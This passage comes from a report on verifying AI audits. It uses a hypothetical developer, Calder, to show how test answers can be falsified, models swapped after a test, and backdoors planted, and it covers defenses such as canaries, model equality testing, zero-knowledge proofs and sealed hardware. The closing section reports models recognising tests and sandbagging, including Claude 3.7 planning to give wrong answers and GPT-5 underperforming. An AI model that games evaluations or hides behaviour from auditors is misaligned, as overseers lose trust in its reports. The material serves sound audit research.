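Calder can get away with two changes because it knows which 400 answers count. Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that keeps this from the developer:

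1. Calder and the laboratory agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000.
2. Calder answers all of them and sends the laboratory a digest, a short code computed from the full list of answers. If Calder alters the list later, it will no longer match the digest.
3. The laboratory picks 400 candidates at random and retrieves only those answers, without Calder learning which ones they are.

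The third step uses private information retrieval. In simplified form, the laboratory sends an encrypted list of 2,000 numbers, all zeros except for a one at the position of the answer it wants. Calder multiplies each answer by the number in the same position and adds the results, without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the answer the laboratory wanted, which only the laboratory can decrypt. One retrieval from a database of about a gigabyte took 0.12 seconds. The laboratory still learns only 400 answers, so Calder reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary test.

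Godinot and colleagues calculate how many answers a developer could change to be confident of passing. If N_min is the size of the smaller group among the candidates, and the developer wants to pass with probability at least 1 − δ, the number is

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min.

For 2,000 balanced candidates and a 95% chance of passing, this gives (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 changes. Five canaries would then catch Calder about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary test.

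The theorem shows only that this many changes are enough, although the paper presents it as the number that the protocol forces a cheating developer to make. Calder could bring the gap among all 2,000 candidates down to the tolerance with 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 changes. That is again 1 answer in 200, so canaries would catch Calder no more often than before. But Calder would have only about an even chance of passing, because the 400 answers the laboratory reads might show a larger gap than the full set.

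A 95% chance also requires fewer than 220 changes, because that figure comes from a cautious bound that holds for any approval rates. If those rates are near 50% and sampling errors follow a bell curve, about 80 changes would be enough, and five canaries would detect them 15% of the time. Both figures require a tolerance well above 5 points. The theorem's method reduces the gap to 21 points below the tolerance, which is impossible if the tolerance is under 21 points.

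With Calder's tolerance of 5 points, the same bell-curve approximation gives these results:

| What Calder does | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance that 5 canaries expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the 400 questions and changes just enough answers | 2 of 400 | 100% | 2% |
| Doesn't know which answers count, and changes nothing | 0 of 2,000 | 43% | 0% |
| Doesn't know, and reduces the gap to 5 points | 10 of 2,000 | 51% | 2% |
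| Doesn't know, and removes the gap entirely | 60 of 2,000 | 76% | 11% |

Hiding the questions therefore lowers Calder's chance of cheating successfully from 98% to about two-thirds. This helps, but the table also shows that the test is too small for this contract. A company that altered no answers would still pass 43% of the time if its model had a 6-point gap, and would fail about a quarter of the time if its model were perfectly fair.

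Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to three real datasets, covering credit card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech. They assumed that a developer wanted to hide half of its model's gap and pass with 80% probability. For racial disparities in the reoffending data, their protocol raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 canaries. For the hate speech data, where the smallest group made up only 8% of the cases, it raised the chance from 1.5% to 2.8%.

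These percentages come from the formulas, not from attempts to catch simulated cheats. In all seven of the paper's cases, 80% confidence was out of reach, so the number of changes under the new protocol is the number needed to remove the gap completely. That is twice the number needed to halve it, which explains the doubling. A developer willing to accept roughly even odds could still halve the gap, with no greater chance of being caught than in an ordinary test.

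The developer also knows all the candidate questions, as the paper acknowledges, so it could have a fairer model answer them all. Only the canaries could then reveal the switch. A stronger design would run the model on encrypted questions that the developer can't read, but this is slow and often requires modifying the model.

### Switching models after the test

Calder could also answer every question truthfully and then replace the model. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) ask how an evaluator can choose questions so that its result would still hold after the replacement. They assume that the new model must give the same answers to the test questions, since the evaluator could ask them again. They call a test "manipulation-proof" if every model that fits the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the evaluator's estimate.

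Testing a random sample may not catch a developer who switches models after the test. Suppose group A has 800 possible applicants and the model declines everyone in group B. The laboratory tests a random half of group A and sees 200 approvals out of 400, so it correctly estimates a 50-point gap in approval rates. The developer could then switch to a model that gives the same 400 answers but approves all of the other 400 applicants in group A, which would raise the gap to 75 points, or none of them, which would lower it to 25.

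The laboratory can learn more from each answer if it knows what kind of model Calder uses. If the model simply approves everyone above some income, the laboratory can sort 1,000 applicants by income and ask about the one in the middle. Each answer halves the range where the cut-off could be, so repeating this about 10 times settles all 1,000 decisions. Calder can't then switch to a different cut-off without contradicting an answer it has already given.

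Yan and Zhang extend this idea to any finite collection of possible models. Call the models that fit the answers so far V. If the gaps of all the models in V are within 2ε of each other, the evaluator can stop and report the midpoint. Otherwise it needs at least one more question, and the number still needed in the worst case is

Cost(V) = 1 + min over questions x of (max over answers y of Cost(V given answer y to x)).

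At each step, the evaluator asks the question that minimises this number, assuming the least helpful answer. No deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer questions, but the calculation is practical only for small problems. Yan and Zhang offer a faster randomised method that asks nearly as few questions, though it involves training many models.

Choosing questions well stops helping when a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that the range of gaps still possible after the test is then

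2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested).

Gaps run from −1 to +1, so a range of 2 means that the evaluator knows nothing about the gap. Testing 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.1 requires testing 95% of each. It does not matter which members of a group the evaluator picks, because the evaluator cannot infer anything about one applicant's answer from another's.

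Experiments with four common types of model showed the same pattern. When an audit covered 10% of the data, simple linear models had little room to change on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models came close to the maximum range of 2 when predicting incomes or exam results, but had a much smaller range when predicting reoffending.

These are worst cases. To reach the limit, Calder would have to approve every untested applicant in one group and decline every untested applicant in the other, and the bank would soon notice. The bank might not notice a change of a few points, though, so the laboratory would have to test again with new questions.

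Another approach accepts that some answers will be false. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method that learns how a model's decisions differ between groups without reconstructing the whole model. One version still works when the developer corrupts its answers, provided the probability of corruption always stays below one half. That condition suits a developer that tampers occasionally. A developer that always falsified the comparisons it most wanted to hide would violate it, and Calder needs only two well-placed false answers.

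### Checking answers against the evaluator's own data

An evaluator may know roughly what honest answers would look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an evaluator that has its own labelled cases, such as past loan applications that experts have judged. A competent model should agree with most of the labels. If the developer's answers disagree too often, the evaluator treats them as manipulated.

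The evaluator has to keep the labels secret from the developer. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the developer knows what the evaluator expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and plausible. A public dataset therefore offers no protection against a developer that knows the evaluator is using it.

Secret labels don't always help either. If the labels show equal approval rates in both groups, Calder's false answers may match them better than its true ones would. In the paper's model, the chance of detection is then zero. It rises as the labels become less fair and as the evaluator tolerates fewer disagreements. But an evaluator who tolerates too few will accuse honest developers, because even good models make mistakes.

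Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on US census records, where the models predicted whether people had jobs, and on photographs of celebrities. To simulate cheating, they used existing methods for making models fairer, which look for a fair set of answers close to the original ones. The simulated developers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. With up to 5,000 test cases, the gap they could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings shown, judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling.

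Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest developers' models perform similarly and false answers stand out. On harder tasks, these models' answers differed from the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so two false answers in 400 would not stand out among the ordinary mistakes.

### What access to the model's internals adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compare what evaluators gain from more access, questions and computing power. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as the evaluator and measured how the networks' performance changed with each resource.

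In the first task, the evaluator estimated the gap between two groups' average scores from classifiers whose answers had not been altered. Asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest evaluators, while access to the classifiers' internal values reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap depends only on the outputs.

In the second task, the evaluator had to identify which responses the simulated developer had altered. To alter a response, the developer received one question but reported the classifier's response to a similar question with the opposite answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the evaluator by how often it rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50.

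When the evaluator saw only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50 no matter how many questions or how much computing power it had. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Using more than about 100 questions per classifier made little further difference.

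This supports giving evaluators deeper access, but the improvement raises the average only to about 0.69. Half the responses in the experiment were false, while Calder would change only 2 in 400. If suspicion scores follow bell curves, an evaluator at 0.69 that flagged 5% of honest responses would flag about 20 of Calder's honest answers and catch at least one of the two false ones only about a third of the time.

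The result for yes-or-no answers is consistent with the case for canaries, because a canary gives the evaluator independent knowledge of what the particular classifier would answer, which Goyal and colleagues' evaluator lacked. The simulated developer also passed on internal values from a real calculation, although for the wrong question. A developer that could invent convincing internal values might be harder to catch. An evaluator that holds the weights can avoid the problem by running the model itself, if it can be sure that customers get a model with the same weights.

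In the third task, the evaluator looked for lies by the model rather than by its developer. The task used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The evaluator trained on lies that the model had been instructed to tell. It averaged 0.99 on lies of the same kind when it had the most data and access, and 0.67 on kinds it hadn't trained on. It did no better than guessing when Llama and Mistral models lied by picking a different answer under pressure. Extra training data sometimes made this worse, probably because the evaluator was learning details specific to the first kind of lie.

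Goyal and colleagues say that their curves don't represent all audits, and a better-designed evaluator might do more with the same resources. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, so it is still unknown whether internal access would expose a developer that altered a large language model's replies.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

A developer doesn't need to alter any answers if it can build the misbehaviour into the model and hide it from every test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company adds a backdoor, a secret way to control the classifier's decisions, and keeps the key. It can then sell applicants a service that tells them which tiny changes to make to get a loan approved, such as altering the last digits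 of the amount.

The first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether the small details of an application contain a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. An evaluator that can only ask questions would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ, which cryptographers believe is impossible with any practical amount of computing.

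An evaluator who could read the classifier's code might spot the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the full weights and training data. The company runs the normal training method on the normal data, but secretly chooses the numbers that the method is supposed to draw at random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. The researchers leave open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods.

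The bank can try to defend itself without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company used them. It could also add random noise to each application to disrupt the hidden signal, but a company that knew about the noise could design the backdoor to survive it. Training the model a little further isn't reliable, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

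The laboratory can still test some safety claims despite these backdoors. Ordinary applicants would almost never trigger one by accident, so the laboratory's estimate of the gap would still be right for them. But no matter how many questions the laboratory asked, it couldn't support a claim that nobody can make the model approve a bad loan.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that data poisoning, a common way of planting backdoors, can't give an attacker this much protection. The attacker adds training examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. If training can teach the model the rule that identifies triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training.

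Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defence both improved with more examples when the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, but both failed when the trigger depended on a rule designed to be as hard to work out as a cryptographic key.

This result is of limited use to an evaluator because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an evaluator with no reason to suspect a backdoor won't have any. Reconstructing a known backdoor is also a different task from discovering that one exists. The result doesn't cover a developer that writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers, both of which Calder could do with its own model.

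### From loan decisions to chat models

The odds of detection are just as poor for Calder's chat model. Suppose the model gives dangerous help in response to 1 in 500 harmful requests, twice the limit in the contract. The laboratory's 3,000 requests would produce about six dangerous replies, and Calder could get a perfect score by replacing them with refusals. Five canaries chosen at random would catch the substitutions less than 1% of the time.

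Here the laboratory can choose much better canaries, because it knows which replies Calder would have to change. Suppose it uses five requests that it already knows the model answers dangerously, and leaves them out of the score. Calder will replace the replies to any that it doesn't recognise as canaries. With q = 0.8, the chance that Calder recognises all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The laboratory can find such requests by using the chat model through ordinary customer accounts that Calder can't link to the laboratory. If the model fails on 1 request in 500, finding five would take about 2,500 requests.

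A chat model may reply differently each time, which complicates the comparison. Suppose each canary gets dangerous help in 90% of attempts. An honest Calder would then refuse at least one of the five canaries 41% of the time, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty. If the laboratory flags Calder only after three or more refusals, it will wrongly flag an honest Calder less than 1% of the time and still catch a dishonest one about 96% of the time.

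Hiding which replies the laboratory reads is less useful here than for the loan model. Calder could run a strict filter over every candidate reply and replace any that looked dangerous. With 30,000 candidates, the filter would have to replace about 60 replies instead of six, but the share would be the same, so each canary would be no more likely to expose it. Godinot and colleagues (2026) expect their guarantees to extend to other measures when there is a limit on how far one changed answer can move the score. Even if they do, the guarantees concern how many answers a developer has to change, and that number hardly matters for Calder's filter.

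The evaluator's own expectations are also harder to use here than with loans. An expert can often say whether a model should approve a loan, but a refusal of a harmful request looks right whether the model or someone at Calder wrote it. If the evaluator's labels described ideal behaviour, the falsified replies would look better than the real ones. The same happens with loans when the evaluator's data is perfectly fair.

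The laboratory's best evidence is therefore a record of the same model's answers to people who aren't testing it. The laboratory can't get that record before release, because there are no ordinary customer accounts yet, or for an unfiltered version, because the public can't use it even after release. In both cases the laboratory needs another way to establish which model produced the replies and that nobody changed them before they reached the laboratory.

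## Proving that the tested system is the one in use

Calder's test result helps the bank only if the bank's customers get the model that the laboratory tested, with the same filters, instructions and settings. Meta's Llama 4 ranking misled customers because the ranked version was not the one they could download. Calder could make a less visible switch by quantising its model, which means storing the weights with less precision to make the model cheaper to run. A quantised model usually gives much the same answers, so customers would probably not notice, but the failure rate the laboratory measured might no longer apply.

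### Comparing replies from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a check that needs no help from the provider. The tester sends the same prompts, several times each, to the service and to a reference copy of the model. The tester then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The score is

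average match between two reference replies + average match between two service replies − 2 × average match between one of each.

If the service runs the reference model, the three averages should be about equal and the score close to zero. Suppose two reference replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two service replies at 16, and a reference reply and a service reply at 10. The score is then 12 + 16 − 2 × 10 = 8. To check whether chance could explain this score, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the score each time.

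With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically caught a quantised or watermarked model 77% of the time, with false alarms in 5% of cases where the model had not been changed. It was much less likely to detect a change when the only difference was storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It always caught a switch to an unrelated model, but caught switches between some closely related Llama models only about three quarters of the time.

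Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Replies from eleven of the services differed from those produced by Meta's published weights. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The provider of a flagged service isn't necessarily cheating, because a watermark or a software bug can also change the replies. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

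Anyone can run a reference copy of Llama because its weights are public, but Calder's weights are secret. The laboratory could instead send its test prompts again later through ordinary customer accounts and compare the replies with those from the original test. However, Calder has already seen those prompts, so it could route them to the tested model and answer all others with a cheaper one.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this trick and several others. A provider can refuse to reveal how much randomness it uses in choosing words, which gives it an innocent explanation for a low benchmark score. It can also withhold the probabilities behind each word, which are the most sensitive evidence of a changed model. Four of the 11 services they surveyed did not offer these probabilities. Software trained to recognise models by their writing style did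 no better than chance at telling quantised models from the originals.

A provider can also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's replies with a quantised version's, the test from Gao and colleagues did no better than chance. The test's score is a squared distance, so replacing a fifth of the replies gives (1/5)² = 1/25 of the score from replacing them all. The tester would need roughly 25 times as many replies to detect the substitution as clearly, which might cost $25 instead of $1. That is affordable, but a larger sample would also pick up harmless differences between different providers' software. The test was also weak in Cai and colleagues' experiments on smaller models, even when every reply came from the substitute.

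Newer work applies these methods to companies that resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one unofficial reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different replies from the official model on two sets of exam questions. It also warns that passing the test doesn't prove a reseller is serving the model it claims to, because the comparison covers only the prompts in the sample. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute model.

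### Committing to a set of weights

A laboratory that has Calder's cooperation can get stronger evidence. Calder can start by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its weights without revealing them:

1. Calder divides the weights into blocks, adds a secret random number to each and computes a digest of each block.
2. It joins the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until only one is left.
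3. It publishes that last digest.

If Calder changes a single weight, the digest of the block containing it changes, as does every digest that depends on that one, including the published digest. Calder can also prove that one block belongs to the model without showing the rest. For a model with a million blocks, it needs to reveal only the block, its random number and 20 other digests. The random numbers stop outsiders from testing guesses about what a block contains.

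If the laboratory has the weights and random numbers, it can compute the digest itself and print the result in its report. The bank then knows which weights the laboratory tested. The bank still doesn't know which weights produced the reply a customer sees, because Calder could publish one model's digest and run another.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

A zero-knowledge proof can connect the reply to the digest by showing the bank that the committed weights, given this request, produce this reply, without revealing the weights. Calder runs the model, records every intermediate result, and publishes a commitment to that record. A formula then turns the commitment into random-looking questions about the record. Calder can't prepare false answers, because it doesn't learn the questions until it has fixed the record.

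A few random questions can check an enormous calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose Calder claims that tables A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns, multiply to give C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion steps. The bank could instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare

A × (B × r) with C × r,

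which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number p, a false C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. With p near 2 billion, one question is almost always enough. Real proofs use more elaborate versions of this check, since the bank can't see the tables.

The same method can prove a test score. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from that data. An outsider can then ask for any calculation on them and receive the result with a proof. The cost started at $10 for a simple recommendation system and $108 for an image classifier. Both models were tiny by today's standards, and a proof of one training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes.

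Proofs now work for much larger models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, and demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to figures from Anthropic in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Each FlashProve proof covers a request of up to 1,024 tokens, is about 19 megabytes, and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

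At that speed, Calder could prove the replies to all 3,000 of the laboratory's requests in under eight hours on one chip, and the laboratory would need about 14 hours to check them. Proving every reply in daily use would be much less practical, because FlashProve uses roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as standard software needs to read the same text. If Calder's users sent 10 million requests of 1,024 tokens each day, the proofs alone would require more than 1,000 H100s running continuously. Calder could use less chip time by committing to every reply and proving only those that the bank later picked at random.

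Maverick normally calculates with rounded decimals, but FlashProve's proof covers a version that uses whole numbers, and the two don't always choose the same words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. If the laboratory tests Calder's ordinary model, a proof about the whole-number version doesn't show that the test result applies to the model customers use. The laboratory would have to test the whole-number version, and Calder would have to serve it.

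*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving that a reply came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The proof also covers the random choice of words and the point at which the reply stops. Proving a 4,096-token sequence takes 92.5 seconds, or 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof applies to a whole-number version of the model, which may be worse than the original; their first choices matched at only 86.3% of positions. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

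Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a provider honestly serving an ordinary model may be unable to produce a proof about the whole-number version of it. Song instead checks random pieces of the original calculation, allowing for rounding. If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. The chance must be this small because a dishonest provider could secretly retry the proof until the checks missed the bad work. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance that any would succeed is below one in a trillion.

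The default settings tolerate cheating that affects just under half the work behind a reply, so a provider could get almost half the words in every reply from another model. But Song argues that realistic cheats, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of that work. Lowering this limit to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The largest model for which Song reports a proof at one of the two stated security levels has only 0.6 billion parameters.

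Other researchers also save time by checking only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divided a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks and proved five of them in about 21 minutes, for a text of at most eight tokens. Two of the five were fixed and three were chosen at random, so someone who falsified a single chunk other than the fixed two would be caught only about 2% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to the record of a run in under 6 milliseconds and reveals randomly chosen parts of it. For comparison, an older method took 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model.

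### Running the model again

If the laboratory has the weights, it can check the system without a proof by rerunning a sample of the requests from Calder's customers and comparing the replies word for word with those the customers received. This takes about as much computation as producing the original replies. However, unaltered copies of the same model often give different replies to the same request.

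Computers round decimals after each step, so the order of additions matters. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word may then change. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to several services, set to choose the most likely word each time, and none of the replies exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

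Checkers can remove the differences between machines' results, allow for them or reproduce them. *EigenAI* (2026) removes them by requiring every machine to use the same type of chip, which is hard for a provider that runs several types. *TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation and accepts any result within it. Tolerances suit ordinary commercial checks, but a determined cheat could hide some changes within them.

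Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduces the rounding exactly by imitating several types of Nvidia chip in software. This works if the provider records enough about how it ran the model and the provider's software avoids certain operations whose order varies unpredictably. The rounding errors are then useful evidence, because different software or hardware would probably produce different errors. *Hawkeye* (2026) also tries to reproduce the behaviour of particular chips, because even a correct second run may not match the first.

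Any of these checks would let the laboratory test Calder's honesty long after release. But the laboratory would need lasting access to the weights and to customers' requests, and the bank may be unwilling to share those requests.

### Running the test inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run an agreed test on an agreed model when neither side wants to show its secrets to the other:

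1. The sealed area starts from published software. The chip computes a digest of that software and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
2. Calder and the laboratory check the signature and the digest. Calder then sends its weights and the laboratory sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the sealed area can read them.
3. The sealed area runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed statement that links it to digests of the model, the questions and the test software. The statement goes into a public log.
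4. When a customer later uses the model, another sealed area loads the weights and stops if their digest doesn't match the log. Each reply comes with its own signed statement.

Calder would never see the questions, so it couldn't pick out the dangerous replies and change them, and the laboratory would never see the weights. This would work even before release, when the laboratory has no customer accounts to compare with.

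Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and each token cost about 48 times as much. If Calder's 3,000 requests took 500 tokens each, the run would cost under $100 but take more than nine days. Most of the slowdown comes from using ordinary processors instead of graphics chips. When Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on an H100 graphics chip, turning on its sealed mode reduced speed by 15% with one user and 3% with 64. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that sealed graphics chips could not yet work together on one model, which rules out the largest models.

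They also had to quantise the model to fit it into the sealed area. The quantised version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The rates of toxic replies were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of only one reply in 500 prompts. The system can prove that the quantised version came from the full one, but not that the two are equally safe.

Everyone who relies on the test result has to trust the maker of the hardware, because a false signature would look the same as a real one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which maker to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the model's weights and the test questions.

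Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, while others trick the processor into treating two addresses as the same piece of memory. AMD updated its chips' built-in software in response to one of these memory attacks. Signed statements identify the software version, so customers can reject statements from versions with known flaws. In 2025, several academic teams used inexpensive equipment to intercept the connection between processor and memory. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their products to withstand attackers with such physical access.

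That reply is reasonable for a customer who rents a cloud company's computers and fears other tenants. It is less reassuring here, because the party suspected of cheating may own the building where the computers are kept. Calder could make its evidence more believable by running the test and the service on another company's machines, since it would then need an accomplice to tamper with them.

| Method | What it can establish | What people must trust | Cost | Largest model shown |
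|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | That a service differs from the reference | That the provider doesn't recognise the test | Under $1 | 70 billion parameters |
| Commitment alone | That the developer hasn't changed the weights it committed to | Standard cryptography | 39 minutes, once per model (FlashProve) | 400 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | That a whole-number version of the model wrote the reply | Cryptography and the checking software | About 72 to 94 times normal chip time | 400 billion |
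| Proof that isn't secret (Sable) | The same, plus random word choice and stopping point | Cryptography and the checking software | 41 to 50 times the running time | 32 billion |
| Proof of random pieces (FlashProve-Next) | That less than half the work was wrong | Cryptography and the rounding limits | 450 seconds in one test | 0.6 billion |
| Sealed hardware | That an agreed test on an agreed model gave this score | The chip maker and whoever guards the machines | 48 times the price per token on ordinary processors | 8 billion |

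For a secret model, every method except comparing replies needs Calder's help, and some need it for as long as the model is in use. Calder's contract with the bank would have to require that help, because a company planning to switch models would have no reason to offer it.

### What a matching model leaves open

Even perfect proof that the tested system is the one in use does not make the test better. If the laboratory left out the disguised requests, sealed hardware will still certify a perfect score.

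The software around the model can also change while the weights stay the same. Willison (2025) recounts on his blog that in August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's models reduced the quality of some of Claude Opus 4.1's replies for 56.5 hours. A digest of the weights would have matched throughout. Song's commitment therefore also covers hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words, but its first version leaves out separate models that filter requests or replies. Calder's contract may depend on such a filter, so the bank should ask for a commitment to the filter as well.

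Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A digest makes part of this easy, since the bank's software could use it to reject any reply from a version that isn't in the laboratory's report. But the digest changes completely after any repair, whether harmless or dangerous, so Calder would have to pay for a new test or persuade the laboratory that the change didn't matter.

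A proof attached to the bank's replies also can't show that Calder has no other model. Ruling that out would require an account of all the computing power Calder uses. Even when the weights, filters and settings all match, customers may see behaviour that the laboratory didn't if the model responds differently to input that looks like a test.

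## When the AI system itself behaves differently under test

Suppose Calder alters no answers and can prove that the bank's customers get exactly the model the laboratory tested. The model gives dangerous help on 1 in 10,000 requests that look like test questions, but on 1 in 200 that look like they come from a real person. If all of the laboratory's 3,000 requests look like test questions, the model has about a 74% chance of passing without a failure. After such a result, Calder would honestly report that the model meets the contract, while the model gave the bank's customers dangerous help five times as often as the contract allows.

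### Recognising, underperforming and cheating

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would anywhere else. Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, makes a model look less capable than it is. Exploiting the scoring, for example by finding the answer key, makes it look more capable.

Recognising a test can stop a model from sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), so the two need to be separated. In an early case from Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, the model read in a biology test's documents that a high score would prevent its release. It planned to give some wrong answers to keep its score below 50%. It then reasoned that the test might really be about its honesty, and submitted the correct answers.

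Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 would do the same unprompted.

A developer can also cause sandbagging by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes two ways this could happen. A developer might try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model but only hide it. Or it might train a model to stop refusing test questions, and the model might learn to give poor answers instead. In both cases the developer would believe that the model's low scores reflected its real abilities.

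### How often models recognise a test

Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning or its internal activations for signs that it is aware of being tested. Apollo checked the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days for the work and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

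Anthropic uses the second method. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

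| Model | What the evaluator counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's test runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test | 41.1% at a very high reasoning setting, 50.6% at the maximum |
| GPT-5.5 | The same, at the very high setting | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks in which the reasoning mentioned a test | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audit transcripts that scored 6 or more | 43% |
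| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 32% |

The table can't show whether Astra recognises tests more often than Mythos 5.2, because the two companies counted different things in different tests. Even one evaluator's figures for the same model can vary. Forkast reports that Apollo found test awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5, while the Astra card gives 27.7%.

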